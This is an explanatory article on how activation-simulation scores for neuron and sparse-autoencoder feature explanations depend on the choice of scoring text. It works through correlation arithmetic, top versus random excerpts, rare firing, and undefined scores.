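# How the choice of text changes activation-simulation scores for neuron and feature explanations

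## How an explanation is scored by simulating activations

A simulation score rates a written explanation of one component of a language model. Suppose the explanation is "this neuron responds to words about the law". Using only this explanation and some new text, a second language model predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word of the text. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the neuron's real responses. A score near 1 means the explanation was enough to predict where the responses rise and fall, and a score near 0 means it didn't help.

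Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Interpretability research had usually begun with people inspecting neurons by hand, which OpenAI argued scales badly to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Its team had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Other groups soon adopted the procedure, often with small but important changes.

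### Neurons, features and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit in one of those layers. For each token, it produces a number called its activation, which depends on that token and the text before it.

Neurons are hard to explain because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated kinds of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features out of many. It takes the vector x of activations at one point in the model and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M is a learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative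 numbers into zero. Each entry of c is one SAE feature. The SAE then rebuilds x from c. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector. It also penalises the total size of the entries of c, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token.

The scoring procedure works the same way for neurons and SAE features because it needs only one value per token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as any function from a model's internal representation to a real number, which covers both. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 post by Cunningham, gives the activations of one SAE feature on a fourteen-token text that lists the prices £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99. The activation is 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign, and zero on the other eleven tokens.

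### From examples to an explanation

The method uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes the explanation, and the simulator predicts activations from it. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

To find examples for each neuron, the OpenAI team first ran GPT-2 XL over a large set of 64-token excerpts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Sources differ on how many excerpts the set contained. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe 60,000 random excerpts from the subject model's training data, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, give 50,000. Cunningham and colleagues also used 50,000 when they applied the protocol to SAE features. In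 either case, the search covers more than three million tokens, and the examples come from the twenty excerpts with the strongest activations, which make up at most 0.04 per cent of the text.

Sources differ in how they rank the "strongest" excerpts. Lee and colleagues describe ranking excerpts by their highest activation on any single token, and Choi and colleagues do the same, but Cunningham's post ranks them by average activation. An excerpt with one sharp spike ranks high under the peak rule, while the average rule favours text in which the feature stays active throughout.

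The explainer then receives five of the top excerpts. In the original prompt, each token appears next to its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and the explainer must write a short phrase that says what the feature responds to. Lee and colleagues point out that this layout takes about four times as many tokens as the bare text, and they found that simpler layouts worked at least as well. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* setting still uses an adapted version of it.

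### From an explanation to predicted activations

The simulator's prompt contains the explanation, a few worked examples from other neurons, a reminder that most activations are 0, and the tokens of a held-out excerpt. It does not include the five excerpts given to the explainer. For each token, the simulator assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the prediction is their probability-weighted average. If the simulator puts 10 per cent on 0, 70 per cent on 1 and 20 per cent on 2, the prediction for that token is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The average preserves some of the simulator's uncertainty, which would be lost if the prediction were simply the most likely number, 1. The simulator can do this for all tokens in one prompt or for one token at a time.

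The weighting requires the simulator's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public API did not provide for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore simulated with GPT-3.5, and Lee and colleagues with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as their simulator. As a result, two published scores can differ because of the simulators used, even when the explanations and text are alike.

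### The correlation

What remains is to compare two lists of numbers. Write p₁, …, pₙ for the predictions on n tokens, a₁, …, aₙ for the true activations, and p̄ and ā for the two averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

The numerator grows when predictions and activations are above or below their respective averages on the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

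*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* illustrates the prediction step with the explanation "the feature activates on legal terminology" and the words "the lawyer went to the court". The post lists only five predictions for the six tokens and no true activations. With the missing zero restored and some invented activations, the sum looks like this:

| Token | Predicted p | True a | p − 3 | a − 1 | Product |
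|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| lawyer | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| went | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| court | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions average 3 and the activations average 1. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to 30, the squared deviations of the predictions to 110, and those of the activations to 12. The score is 30 / √(110 × 12), or about 0.83. Nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from "court", where the simulator predicted 8 and the feature barely fired. If it had predicted 2 there, the score would have been 0.97.

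Halving all six predictions leaves the score at 0.83. The deviations in the fourth column shrink by half, but the factor of one half appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Adding 5 to every prediction also leaves the score unchanged, because the average rises by 5 too and the deviations stay the same. The procedure depends on this property because predictions run from 0 to 10, while the true activations are in the subject model's own units, which a simulator can't infer from a phrase like "legal terminology". As a result, a simulator can be wrong about a feature's overall level on every token without lowering its score.

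The formula scores a narrow explanation of the currency feature lower than a better one. GPT-4 explained the feature as the dollar sign in financial data. If a simulator applied this explanation literally, predicting 10 on the dollar sign and 0 elsewhere, its predictions would correlate at 0.55 with the fourteen real values. Predicting 10 on all three currency signs would give a correlation of 0.98.

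If either list is constant, its deviations are all zero, so the formula divides by zero and the score is undefined. This happens whenever the feature does not activate anywhere in the text, which is normal for many features.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used correlation partly to save compute. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the method they trusted most was to replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measure how far its output probabilities move, relative to the effect of replacing the activations with the neuron's average. This takes a lot of compute, and the OpenAI team found correlation to be a reasonable substitute. Correlation with activations still covers only what activates a feature, not what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might serve to capitalise the next word or to count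 sentences, and the same explanation would score equally well in both cases.

### One correlation or many

A scoring run covers several excerpts, which can be combined into one score in two ways. The pooled score is a single correlation computed over the tokens of all excerpts together. The alternative is to compute a correlation for each excerpt and average the results. OpenAI's released code stores the correlation for each excerpt and the pooled correlation, and uses the pooled one as the explanation's score.

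The correlation within each excerpt and the correlation over pooled tokens can disagree almost completely. For example, suppose one four-token excerpt has true activations of 6, 8, 6, 8 and predictions of 9, 9, 7, 7, and another has true activations of 0, 2, 0, 2 and predictions of 2, 2, 0, 0. The correlation within each excerpt is zero because the predictions don't track which tokens have higher activations. Over all eight tokens it is 0.91 because the predictions are higher in the more active excerpt.

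If the simulator now predicts 0, 2, 0, 2 for both excerpts, it gets every rise and fall right but misses the difference in level between them. The per-excerpt correlations average 1, but the pooled score drops to 0.32. Computing a separate correlation for each excerpt in effect allows each one its own scale and offset.

Descriptions of the method are often imprecise on this point. Choi and colleagues' overview describes an average correlation across the held-out set, but their full definition computes one correlation over all tokens, as OpenAI did. Averaging correlations across excerpts would also be a problem when the neuron or feature never activates in an excerpt, because the correlation for that excerpt is undefined.

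### Which excerpts go into the score

A pooled score depends on which excerpts go into the correlation. Top-only scoring uses excerpts chosen from those that activate the feature most strongly, excluding any the explainer saw. Random-only scoring uses excerpts drawn at random. Top-and-random scoring pools both kinds before computing the correlation, so its score is generally not the average of the other two.

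Papers that use these names choose their excerpts differently. Cunningham and colleagues pool five top excerpts with five random ones, 640 tokens in all. Choi and colleagues pool twenty top excerpts with five random ones, all from a separate part of their data that was not searched for the explainer's examples. Both groups built on Bills and colleagues, but half of Cunningham and colleagues' excerpts are random, compared with a fifth of Choi and colleagues'.

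Cunningham and colleagues draw their "random" excerpts only from those in which the feature's activation varies, which excludes any excerpt where the feature is inactive throughout. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* notes that, because SAE features are inactive on most text, this rule makes their random excerpts resemble the top ones in theme. The protocol also skips any feature that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 excerpts, so the rarest features get no score.

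### Why OpenAI mixed the two

An explanation should hold for whatever the subject model reads, which seems to favor scoring it on random text. Bills and colleagues reported random-only scores, but they also reported top-and-random scores, for two reasons that Atkinson and Feucht relay.

One reason for top-and-random scoring is that neurons fire rarely, so a modest random sample may contain few activations or none, and the correlation then depends on only a few tokens. Cunningham and colleagues likewise argue that 640 random tokens will probably contain no strong activations except for the most common features. They add that random text would be preferable if the sample were large enough. By this reasoning, top-and-random scoring is needed only when the budget is too small for a large random sample.

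The other reason for adding top excerpts is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A short phrase may well describe such a neuron's strongest activations, but there may be none that describes all of its behaviour. Using top excerpts lets researchers test the explaining method as if this problem had already been solved. A larger random sample would not remove the problem and would only give a more precise measurement of it. This reasoning also limits what a high score can mean. When OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, it interpreted this as accounting for most of each neuron's *top-activating* behaviour rather than its behaviour as a whole.

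Choi and colleagues include random excerpts in the pool to penalise broad descriptions. An explanation such as "technical terms" may fit every top excerpt of a neuron that responds only to reinforcement learning, so the simulator has little chance to make errors if only top excerpts are scored. On random text, the same explanation leads the simulator to predict activity on tokens where the neuron is inactive, and these false alarms lower the correlation. The size of the drop depends on how much random text the pool contains.

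## The arithmetic of mixing top and random text

Adding random text to a sample changes how often the feature fires in it and how many chances the simulator has to predict activity where there is none. Both effects are easiest to calculate for a feature that is either on or off. This is a reasonable place to start because, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, SAE features fire so rarely that most of a feature's variance should come from whether it is active, and much less from how strongly.

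### A feature that is either on or off

Let the true activation be 1 on tokens where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere, and let the simulator also predict only 1 or 0. The firing rate p is the share of tokens in the sample that are active. The hit rate h is the share of active tokens on which the simulator predicts 1, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of inactive tokens on which it predicts 1. The simulator therefore predicts 1 on a share q = hp + f(1 − p) of all tokens.

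The covariance of two lists is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. Here the product is 1 only on hits, which make up a share hp of the tokens, so the covariance is hp − pq. Substituting the expression for q turns this into p(1 − p)(h − f). A list of zeros and ones with average p has variance p(1 − p), and the predictions have variance q(1 − q) for the same reason. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the score:

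$$r = (h-f)\,\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = hp + f(1-p)$$

The counts below are for 100,000 tokens, with the explanation and simulator fixed at h = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Only the firing rate in the sample changes.

| Firing rate in the sample | Hits | False alarms | Share of predicted activity that is correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 999 | 8% | 0.27 |
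| 0.01 | 900 | 990 | 48% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% | 0.89 |

Across the rows, hits grow a thousandfold while false alarms hardly change. When the feature fires on one token in a thousand, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces eleven false alarms for every hit. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature activates in less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts.

The hit rate is also called *recall*, and *precision* is the share of predicted activity that is correct. When active tokens are rare, the score is close to the square root of recall times precision. In the second row that is √(0.9 × 0.083), or 0.27. Recall is the same in every row, so the score changes only because precision does.

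A perfect simulator has h = 1 and f = 0, so q equals p and the score is 1 at any firing rate. The mix of text therefore affects the score only when the simulator makes errors, and the effect is far larger for false alarms than for misses. With h still at 0.9 but no false alarms, the score is between 0.94 and 0.95 in all four rows. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the score from 0.27 to 0.65 at a firing rate of 0.001, but only from 0.89 to 0.94 at a firing rate of 0.1.

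Suppose a feature is active on one in five tokens in its top excerpts and one in a thousand in random excerpts. With the same h and f throughout, the score is 0.91 on top excerpts alone and 0.27 on random excerpts alone. Cunningham and colleagues' mix of five top and five random excerpts gives 0.89, and Choi and colleagues' mix of twenty top and five random gives 0.91. Choi and colleagues add the five random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, but they lower the score on top excerpts alone by less than 0.01. A pool with five top excerpts would need about 106 random ones to bring the score down to 0.65.

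Real activations vary in strength, so even a simulator that identifies every active token would fall short of 1 if it predicted the same value on all of them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, derives a formula for a closely related case that gives the ceiling here:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}}$$

The quantity κ is the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. For the currency feature, κ is about 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.98, which is the score the explanation covering all three signs received. If κ were 1, the ceiling for a rare feature would be about 0.71. The on/off formula is therefore a good approximation when a feature's non-zero activations are similar, and a rougher one when they range from faint to very strong.

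### Variation within excerpts and between them

The on/off calculation treats the sample as one long list of tokens, but in practice the tokens come in excerpts. The pooled score can be high even when the predictions miss all the variation within each excerpt, as in the earlier four-token example. How high the score is in such cases depends on the mix of top and random text.

Suppose half of the excerpts are top excerpts with an average activation of 5, and half are random excerpts with an average of 0. Activations within each excerpt have a standard deviation of 1. (Some activations are then negative, which is possible for a neuron or a direction but not for an SAE feature with a ReLU.) The predictions have the same averages and spread, but within each excerpt they are uncorrelated with the real activations.

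The overall average is 2.5, so every excerpt's average lies 2.5 above or below it. These differences contribute 2.5² = 6.25 to the covariance, and the variation inside excerpts contributes nothing. Each list has a variance of 6.25 + 1 = 7.25, so the pooled correlation is 6.25 / 7.25, or about 0.86. If the researcher scores only the top excerpts or only the random ones, all the averages are equal, so the 6.25 disappears and the score is zero.

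Chen states the general rule, which splits any pooled score into a between-excerpt part and a within-excerpt part:

$$r = r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta \;+\; r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\,\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}$$

Here r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average true and predicted activations, weighted by excerpt length. The correlation r_w is between true and predicted activations across all tokens in the pool, after subtracting the corresponding excerpt average from each value. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, r_b is 1, r_w is 0, and both shares are 0.86.

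The researcher's choice of mix sets η. With a share w of top excerpts, the between-excerpt variance in the example is 25w(1 − w), which is largest at w = 0.5, so getting the levels right raises the score most with an even split. The pooled score falls to 0.80 when top excerpts make up 80 per cent of the pool, to 0.54 when they make up 5 per cent and to 0.20 when they make up 1 per cent. The simulator is equally unable to predict the variation within excerpts in all of these cases.

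The split also shows that cruder predictions can score higher. If the simulator in the even mix predicted 5 on every token of a top excerpt and 0 on every token of a random one, its score would rise from 0.86 to 0.93. Predictions that are constant within each excerpt can score at most η, which they reach by predicting each excerpt's true average.

Real features can behave much like the invented one. Some directions in the residual stream, the vector that a model's layers successively update, have high pooled scores but scores near zero within individual excerpts. Results for ordinary neurons are more mixed. Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, which includes GPT-4's explanations, the scoring excerpts and GPT-4's prediction for each token. The average η was 0.288, while GPT-4's average score was 0.160. Someone who knew only each excerpt's average activation could have outscored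 GPT-4 by predicting that average for every token in the excerpt.

OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, so a cruder test is to predict 1 throughout the first five excerpts and 0 afterwards. This rule uses neither the explanation nor the text, but it scored 0.227 on average and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. A pooled score of 0.16 or 0.23 is therefore not by itself evidence that a simulator can distinguish between tokens within an excerpt. GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so the rule's score doesn't show how GPT-4 made its predictions. GPT-4's within-excerpt correlation averaged 0.143, and putting the averages into the formula suggests that roughly 0.13 of its average score of 0.160 came from within the excerpts.

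The same problem affects comparisons between simulators. Chen gave the same explanations and excerpts to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4, but 0.027 of that lead came from differences between excerpts and only 0.010 from differences within them. The pooled scores are therefore a poor measure of which simulator is better at locating the active tokens.

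Chen used a different sample for 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, combining five random excerpts with five that contained an activation anywhere in the text. The average η was only 0.166, and most of Jev's score came from within excerpts (0.285 of 0.331). A mixed sample's score therefore doesn't always come mainly from differences in level between excerpts. That depends on how far apart the levels are and on what the simulator can predict within an excerpt.

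### Why top excerpts can also lower a score

The false-alarm rate, held constant so far, is an average over the silent tokens in the sample, and some of these are much easier to predict correctly than others. For example, a feature might fire on "lawyer" and have the explanation "legal terminology". Its top excerpts are likely to be about trials and contracts, so they contain many near misses, which are words such as "judge" and "court" that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. A random excerpt about gardening has hardly any near misses, so the simulator can correctly predict silence throughout.

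This difference can reverse the order of the scores. In this example, the firing rates are still one in five for top text and one in a thousand for random text, and the hit rate is still 0.9, but the simulator now raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of silent tokens in top excerpts and 0.1 per cent in random ones. The top-only score is 0.59 and the random-only score is 0.65. Pooling equal amounts of both also gives 0.65, so adding random text to the top excerpts raises the score. It rises because the random excerpts add many silent tokens that the simulator gets right, and because the two kinds of excerpt differ clearly in activation level.

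The hit rate can also change with the text. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest examples with explanations written from examples across its whole range. Explanations from the strongest examples were better at ruling out text where the feature is inactive, but they missed more of the activating examples, especially the weak ones. Most activations in random text are weak, so these explanations have a lower hit rate there than on top excerpts. If h fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in random text, the random-only score in the last example would drop from 0.65 to 0.41.

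Top-only text can lower a score even when the simulator's errors are no larger than elsewhere, because it may cover only a narrow range of activations. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose each prediction equals the true activation plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If the true activations in a sample have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 3 / √(3² + 2²), or 0.83. If a researcher keeps only text in which the feature is strongly active, and the standard deviation of the activations shrinks to 1, the correlation falls to 1 / √(1² + 2²), or 0.45, because the activations vary less while the errors stay the same size.

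How much this matters depends on how the activations vary within an excerpt. A feature that spikes on one word and is inactive on the other 63 tokens covers its full range in every top excerpt, while one that stays high throughout a passage of numbers does not. Given the explanation "numbers", a simulator might predict almost the same value on every token of such a passage, so the correlation would depend on tiny differences. The on/off formula shows a similar effect. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.01, raising the firing rate from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.68. At the higher rate, misses are almost as numerous as the tokens on which the simulator correctly predicts no activation.

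Random-only text can also restrict the range of activations, since it seldom includes the feature's strongest ones. A gap between a top-only and a random-only score therefore has several possible causes, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which apply. A low top-only score may reflect a vague explanation, a simulator that cannot rank strong activations, or a feature whose activation hardly varies in the excerpts.

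### The word "stop"

Top-and-random scoring most clearly fails to catch errors when an explanation is too broad in a way that ordinary text rarely exposes. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every activation, but low precision because it also covers many uses of "stop" on which the feature does not fire. The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall.

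Suppose "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, and one occurrence in ten follows "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the broad explanation, "the word stop", predicts activity on every occurrence. It catches every real activation, but only a tenth of these predictions are correct. On a very large random sample, it would score about √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32.

If a researcher scores the same explanation on five top excerpts, each containing one "don't stop", and five random excerpts, the random part has 320 tokens and about a 3 per cent chance of containing "stop". In the other 97 per cent of draws, the simulator makes no errors and the explanation scores 1. One stray "stop" lowers the score only to 0.91. Even with 500 random excerpts, the researcher should expect only about three stray occurrences, and three false alarms against five hits give a score of 0.79.

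Cunningham and colleagues' rule for choosing random excerpts would not help, because each excerpt would have to contain another "don't stop" or "won't stop". The simulator would make five more correct predictions, and an ordinary "stop" would still appear only by chance.

The narrow explanation can also score too high. If "don't" precedes 70 per cent of the activations, the explanation that mentions only "don't" has a recall of 0.7 and perfect precision, so it scores about 0.84 on a large random sample. But if all five top excerpts happen to contain "don't stop" and the random ones contain no activation, it scores 1, the same as the broad explanation and the correct one.

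*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses this example, with "don't stop" and "can't stop", and takes it from OpenAI's work on neurons. Gao and colleagues argue that the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall, and that the failure becomes more severe as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific. The arithmetic supports this. If the feature fired on only one "stop" in a hundred, the broad explanation's score on a very large random sample would fall from 0.32 to 0.10, while its usual score on the ten excerpts would remain 1.

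EleutherAI likewise calls simulation scoring biased toward recall. In the calculation, the bias comes from the sample, since the same correlation gives the broad explanation a low score on enough random text. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* by testing many ways of scoring explanations. Correlation penalised explanations that were too general when inputs were drawn uniformly, but often did not when they were a mix of top and random inputs. They explain that heavily oversampling the inputs with the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

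The obvious remedy is to use more random text, but simulating it is expensive. At the frequencies assumed above, a researcher would have to simulate about 111,000 tokens, or more than 1,700 excerpts, to find ten ordinary uses of "stop", and then repeat the process for other features with other confusable words. A smaller sample costs less, but the score is noisier because the feature rarely fires. Gao and colleagues judged precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they turned to Neuron to Graph, whose explanations are short token patterns with wildcards. These patterns are much cheaper to check against text, but they can express far less than an English sentence.

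EleutherAI also tried to find counterexamples that random sampling would seldom find, by using text that activates a feature's neighbours. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Neighbours are features with similar directions, and they may respond to similar text. EleutherAI regarded its first attempt as unfinished because it did not thoroughly account for neighbours that fire together. Deliberately adding counterexamples also makes them more common in the sample than in ordinary text, so a score meant to describe ordinary text would need reweighting.

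## Why rare firing makes scores unreliable

Most of the scores so far were calculated as if there were enough text for hit and false-alarm rates to stabilize, but real scoring runs are short. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) says that Bills and colleagues simulated each neuron on five to ten new excerpts, which is 320 to 640 tokens. In a random sample of that length, many SAE features fire at most once.

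### How rarely features fire

The average firing rate of an SAE's features is the number active on a typical token divided by the total number of features. Paulo and colleagues list the number active per token for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. In the SAEs with about 131,000 features, between 30 and 66 are active per token, depending on the layer, so the average rate is 0.02 to 0.05 per cent. The SAEs with about 16,000 features have about as many active (32 to 69), so their average rate is 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, roughly eight times that of the larger SAEs.

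Even these averages can overstate how often a typical feature fires, because a few very active features pull them up. In the several families of SAEs compared in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), typically 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of an SAE's features fire on more than 90 per cent of inputs, though the share was 10 per cent in one extreme case. By contrast, when Paulo and colleagues ran one of the larger Gemma SAEs over 10 million tokens, about 30 per cent of its features fired no more than 200 times, or at most once in 50,000 tokens, and 15 per cent never fired.

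Those shares fell to 15 per cent and 1 per cent on the Pile, a public text collection closer to the SAE's training data. Length also matters. The first test used excerpts of 256 tokens, and with excerpts of 1,024 tokens, only 5 per cent of the features never fired. A feature can therefore fail to fire because the excerpt is too short or comes from the wrong collection.

Firing rates for individual features show the same spread. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one that responds to "score" and "scores" with an activation density of 0.080 per cent, or one token in 1,250. *ContextBench* (2025), a test of methods for writing text that activates chosen features, counts a feature from the Gemma Scope collection as low-density below 0.1 per cent and high-density above 0.5 per cent. For the Llama Scope collection, the cut-offs are 0.012 and 0.061 per cent. Rare firing is less of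 a problem in small SAEs. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies SAEs with 4,096 features, the median rate was 0.8 to 1.0 per cent for features with no close match in a reference SAE and at least 2.5 per cent for features with one.

### Samples with no firing at all

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability p, the probability that it never fires in a sample of n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five random excerpts hold 320 tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 never fires in about 73 per cent of such samples (0.999³²⁰ ≈ 0.73).

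Real firings cluster in certain texts, so they are not independent. A feature for legal terms may fire many times in a trial report and never in a recipe. If a feature fires on five tokens in every excerpt where it fires at all, the same number of firings falls in fewer excerpts. The share of excerpts with any firing is then 64p/5, and the probability that five random excerpts all miss the feature is (1 − 64p/5)⁵.

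| Firing rate in ordinary text | Example | No firing in 320 tokens, if independent | No firing, if in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Common feature in a 4,096-feature SAE | 0.03% | 15% |
| 0.1% | Upper limit for "low density" in Gemma Scope | 73% | 94% |
| 0.08% | The "score" feature | 77% | 95% |
| 0.01% | Just under "low density" in Llama Scope | 97% | 99% |
| 0.002% | 200 firings in 10 million tokens | 99.4% | 99.9% |

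Clustering also makes a sample that contains firings less informative. Five firings in one report of a trial provide less evidence about the feature than five in unrelated passages, because the simulator's success or failure on one is likely to repeat on the others. The number of excerpts therefore matters more than the number of tokens.

A researcher needs 47 random excerpts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one firing of a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, or 233 if the firings come in groups of five. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, the figures are 469 and 2,339. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features on 100 short contexts each costs about $3,600 with the cheaper of two ways to run the simulator. At the same price per context, using 2,339 excerpts for each feature would cost more than $80,000, and a feature's excerpts would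 often contain only one or two groups of firings.

### What to do when the score is undefined

Top-and-random samples always contain firings, so undefined correlations mainly affect random-only scores. If the feature never fires in a sample of 320 tokens, a simulator gets no credit for predicting this correctly and no penalty for wrongly predicting that it fires on twenty of them.

In OpenAI's released code, the file *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py* allows for a missing score when the feature is silent. It also has fields for two alternatives to the correlation, but neither avoids the problem. R² divides by the variance of the true activations and the other measure divides by their average absolute size, both of which are zero for a silent feature.

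If a feature never fires in the sampled text, a researcher can drop it, record a score of zero or draw new text until it fires. Each choice changes the average differently. For example, a researcher might score 100 common features that fire on 1 per cent of tokens and 100 rare ones that fire on 0.01 per cent, using 320 random tokens for each feature. If firings are independent and all the features have the earlier hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.01, the expected results are as follows.

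| Treatment of silent samples | Features in the average | Mean score, common | Mean score, rare | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (very large sample) | 200 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Drop the feature | about 99 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Record zero | 200 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Redraw until it fires | 200 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Dropping features leaves about 96 of the common ones and only three of the rare ones, so the average reflects almost only the common features. The three remaining rare features also score far too high. If a feature fires at all in a 320-token sample, its firing rate there is at least 0.3 per cent, thirty times the rare features' real rate, and a sample that small contains only about three false alarms. Redrawing keeps all the rare features but inflates all their scores in the same way.

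Recording zero for silent samples has the opposite fault. A score of zero normally means the predictions were no better than chance, but here it means the feature did not fire. Even a perfect explanation and simulator would average only 0.03 on the rare features, because 97 per cent of their samples are silent. Ranking features by this score would largely rank them by how often they fire.

Published studies often drop some features, usually before scoring and based on how often they fire in a larger search. Cunningham and colleagues require a feature to fire in at least 20 excerpts, a rule that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes. This is a mild filter. If each firing is in a different excerpt, it removes only features that fire less than once in 160,000 tokens. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would usually pass, even though a random sample of 320 tokens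 would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time.

Other filters remove much more. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which tests whether features activate on newly generated text, requires each feature to have at least 15 activating samples in 2 million tokens and to still activate on at least 90 per cent of its examples after they are shortened. Many features fail the second requirement. Together, these filters excluded 51 per cent of features in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent in those with a million. The paper acknowledges that this filtering may favour simpler features. The filtering also complicates comparisons between SAEs of different sizes, because the larger SAE's average covers a smaller, more selective share of its features.

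van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, give the numbers for a search of 320,000 tokens from the Pile. Of 300 randomly chosen features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, 258 had at least one activating example, but only 143 had the ten that the team wanted to show the explainer. For the larger model Apertus-8B, the team tried 2,000 features to find 244 with an example. The choice of collection mattered too, since only 215 of the Pythia features had an example in Wikipedia. The team calls the resulting selection bias small, but the Apertus scores still describe only about one in eight of the features tried.

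van der Ben and colleagues explain the low yield for Apertus by the SAE's average firing rate, which is 160 active features out of 65,536, or 0.24 per cent. That rate cannot be the explanation by itself. A feature firing at 0.24 per cent would do so about 780 times in 320,000 tokens, so nearly every feature would have an example. Most features must fire much less often than the average, or too weakly to reach the minimum activation that the team set for Apertus.

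### How one token can decide a score

A defined score can still depend on a single token. If the feature fires only on token j of n, the correlation simplifies to

$$r = \frac{p_j-\bar p}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{1-1/n}}$$

where the p's are the simulator's predictions, as before. The strength of the true activation cancels out. The score depends only on how far the prediction for token j stands out from the other predictions.

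In a sample of 320 tokens where the neuron or feature fires on only one, a simulator that predicts activity on that token and nowhere else scores 1. One false alarm lowers the score to 0.71, three lower it to 0.50, and nine lower it to 0.31. If the simulator instead predicts activity only on the next token, it scores −0.003, even though it found the right passage.

Misplaced predictions can lower scores even when the sample is large. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a Gemma feature explained as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The explanation scored only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of each URL would activate the feature. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where a language model judges whether tokens already marked in the text fit the explanation. These scores came from 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, so a larger sample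 does not remove the difficulty, but in a small sample a single misplaced prediction can determine the whole score.

Correlation ignores scale, so if a neuron or feature fires on only one token, a prediction of 0.01 on that token and 0 elsewhere scores 1, the same as an exact prediction. A simulator whose most likely prediction is 0 for every token may still give some tokens a slightly higher probability of activity than others, and these tiny differences can determine the score.

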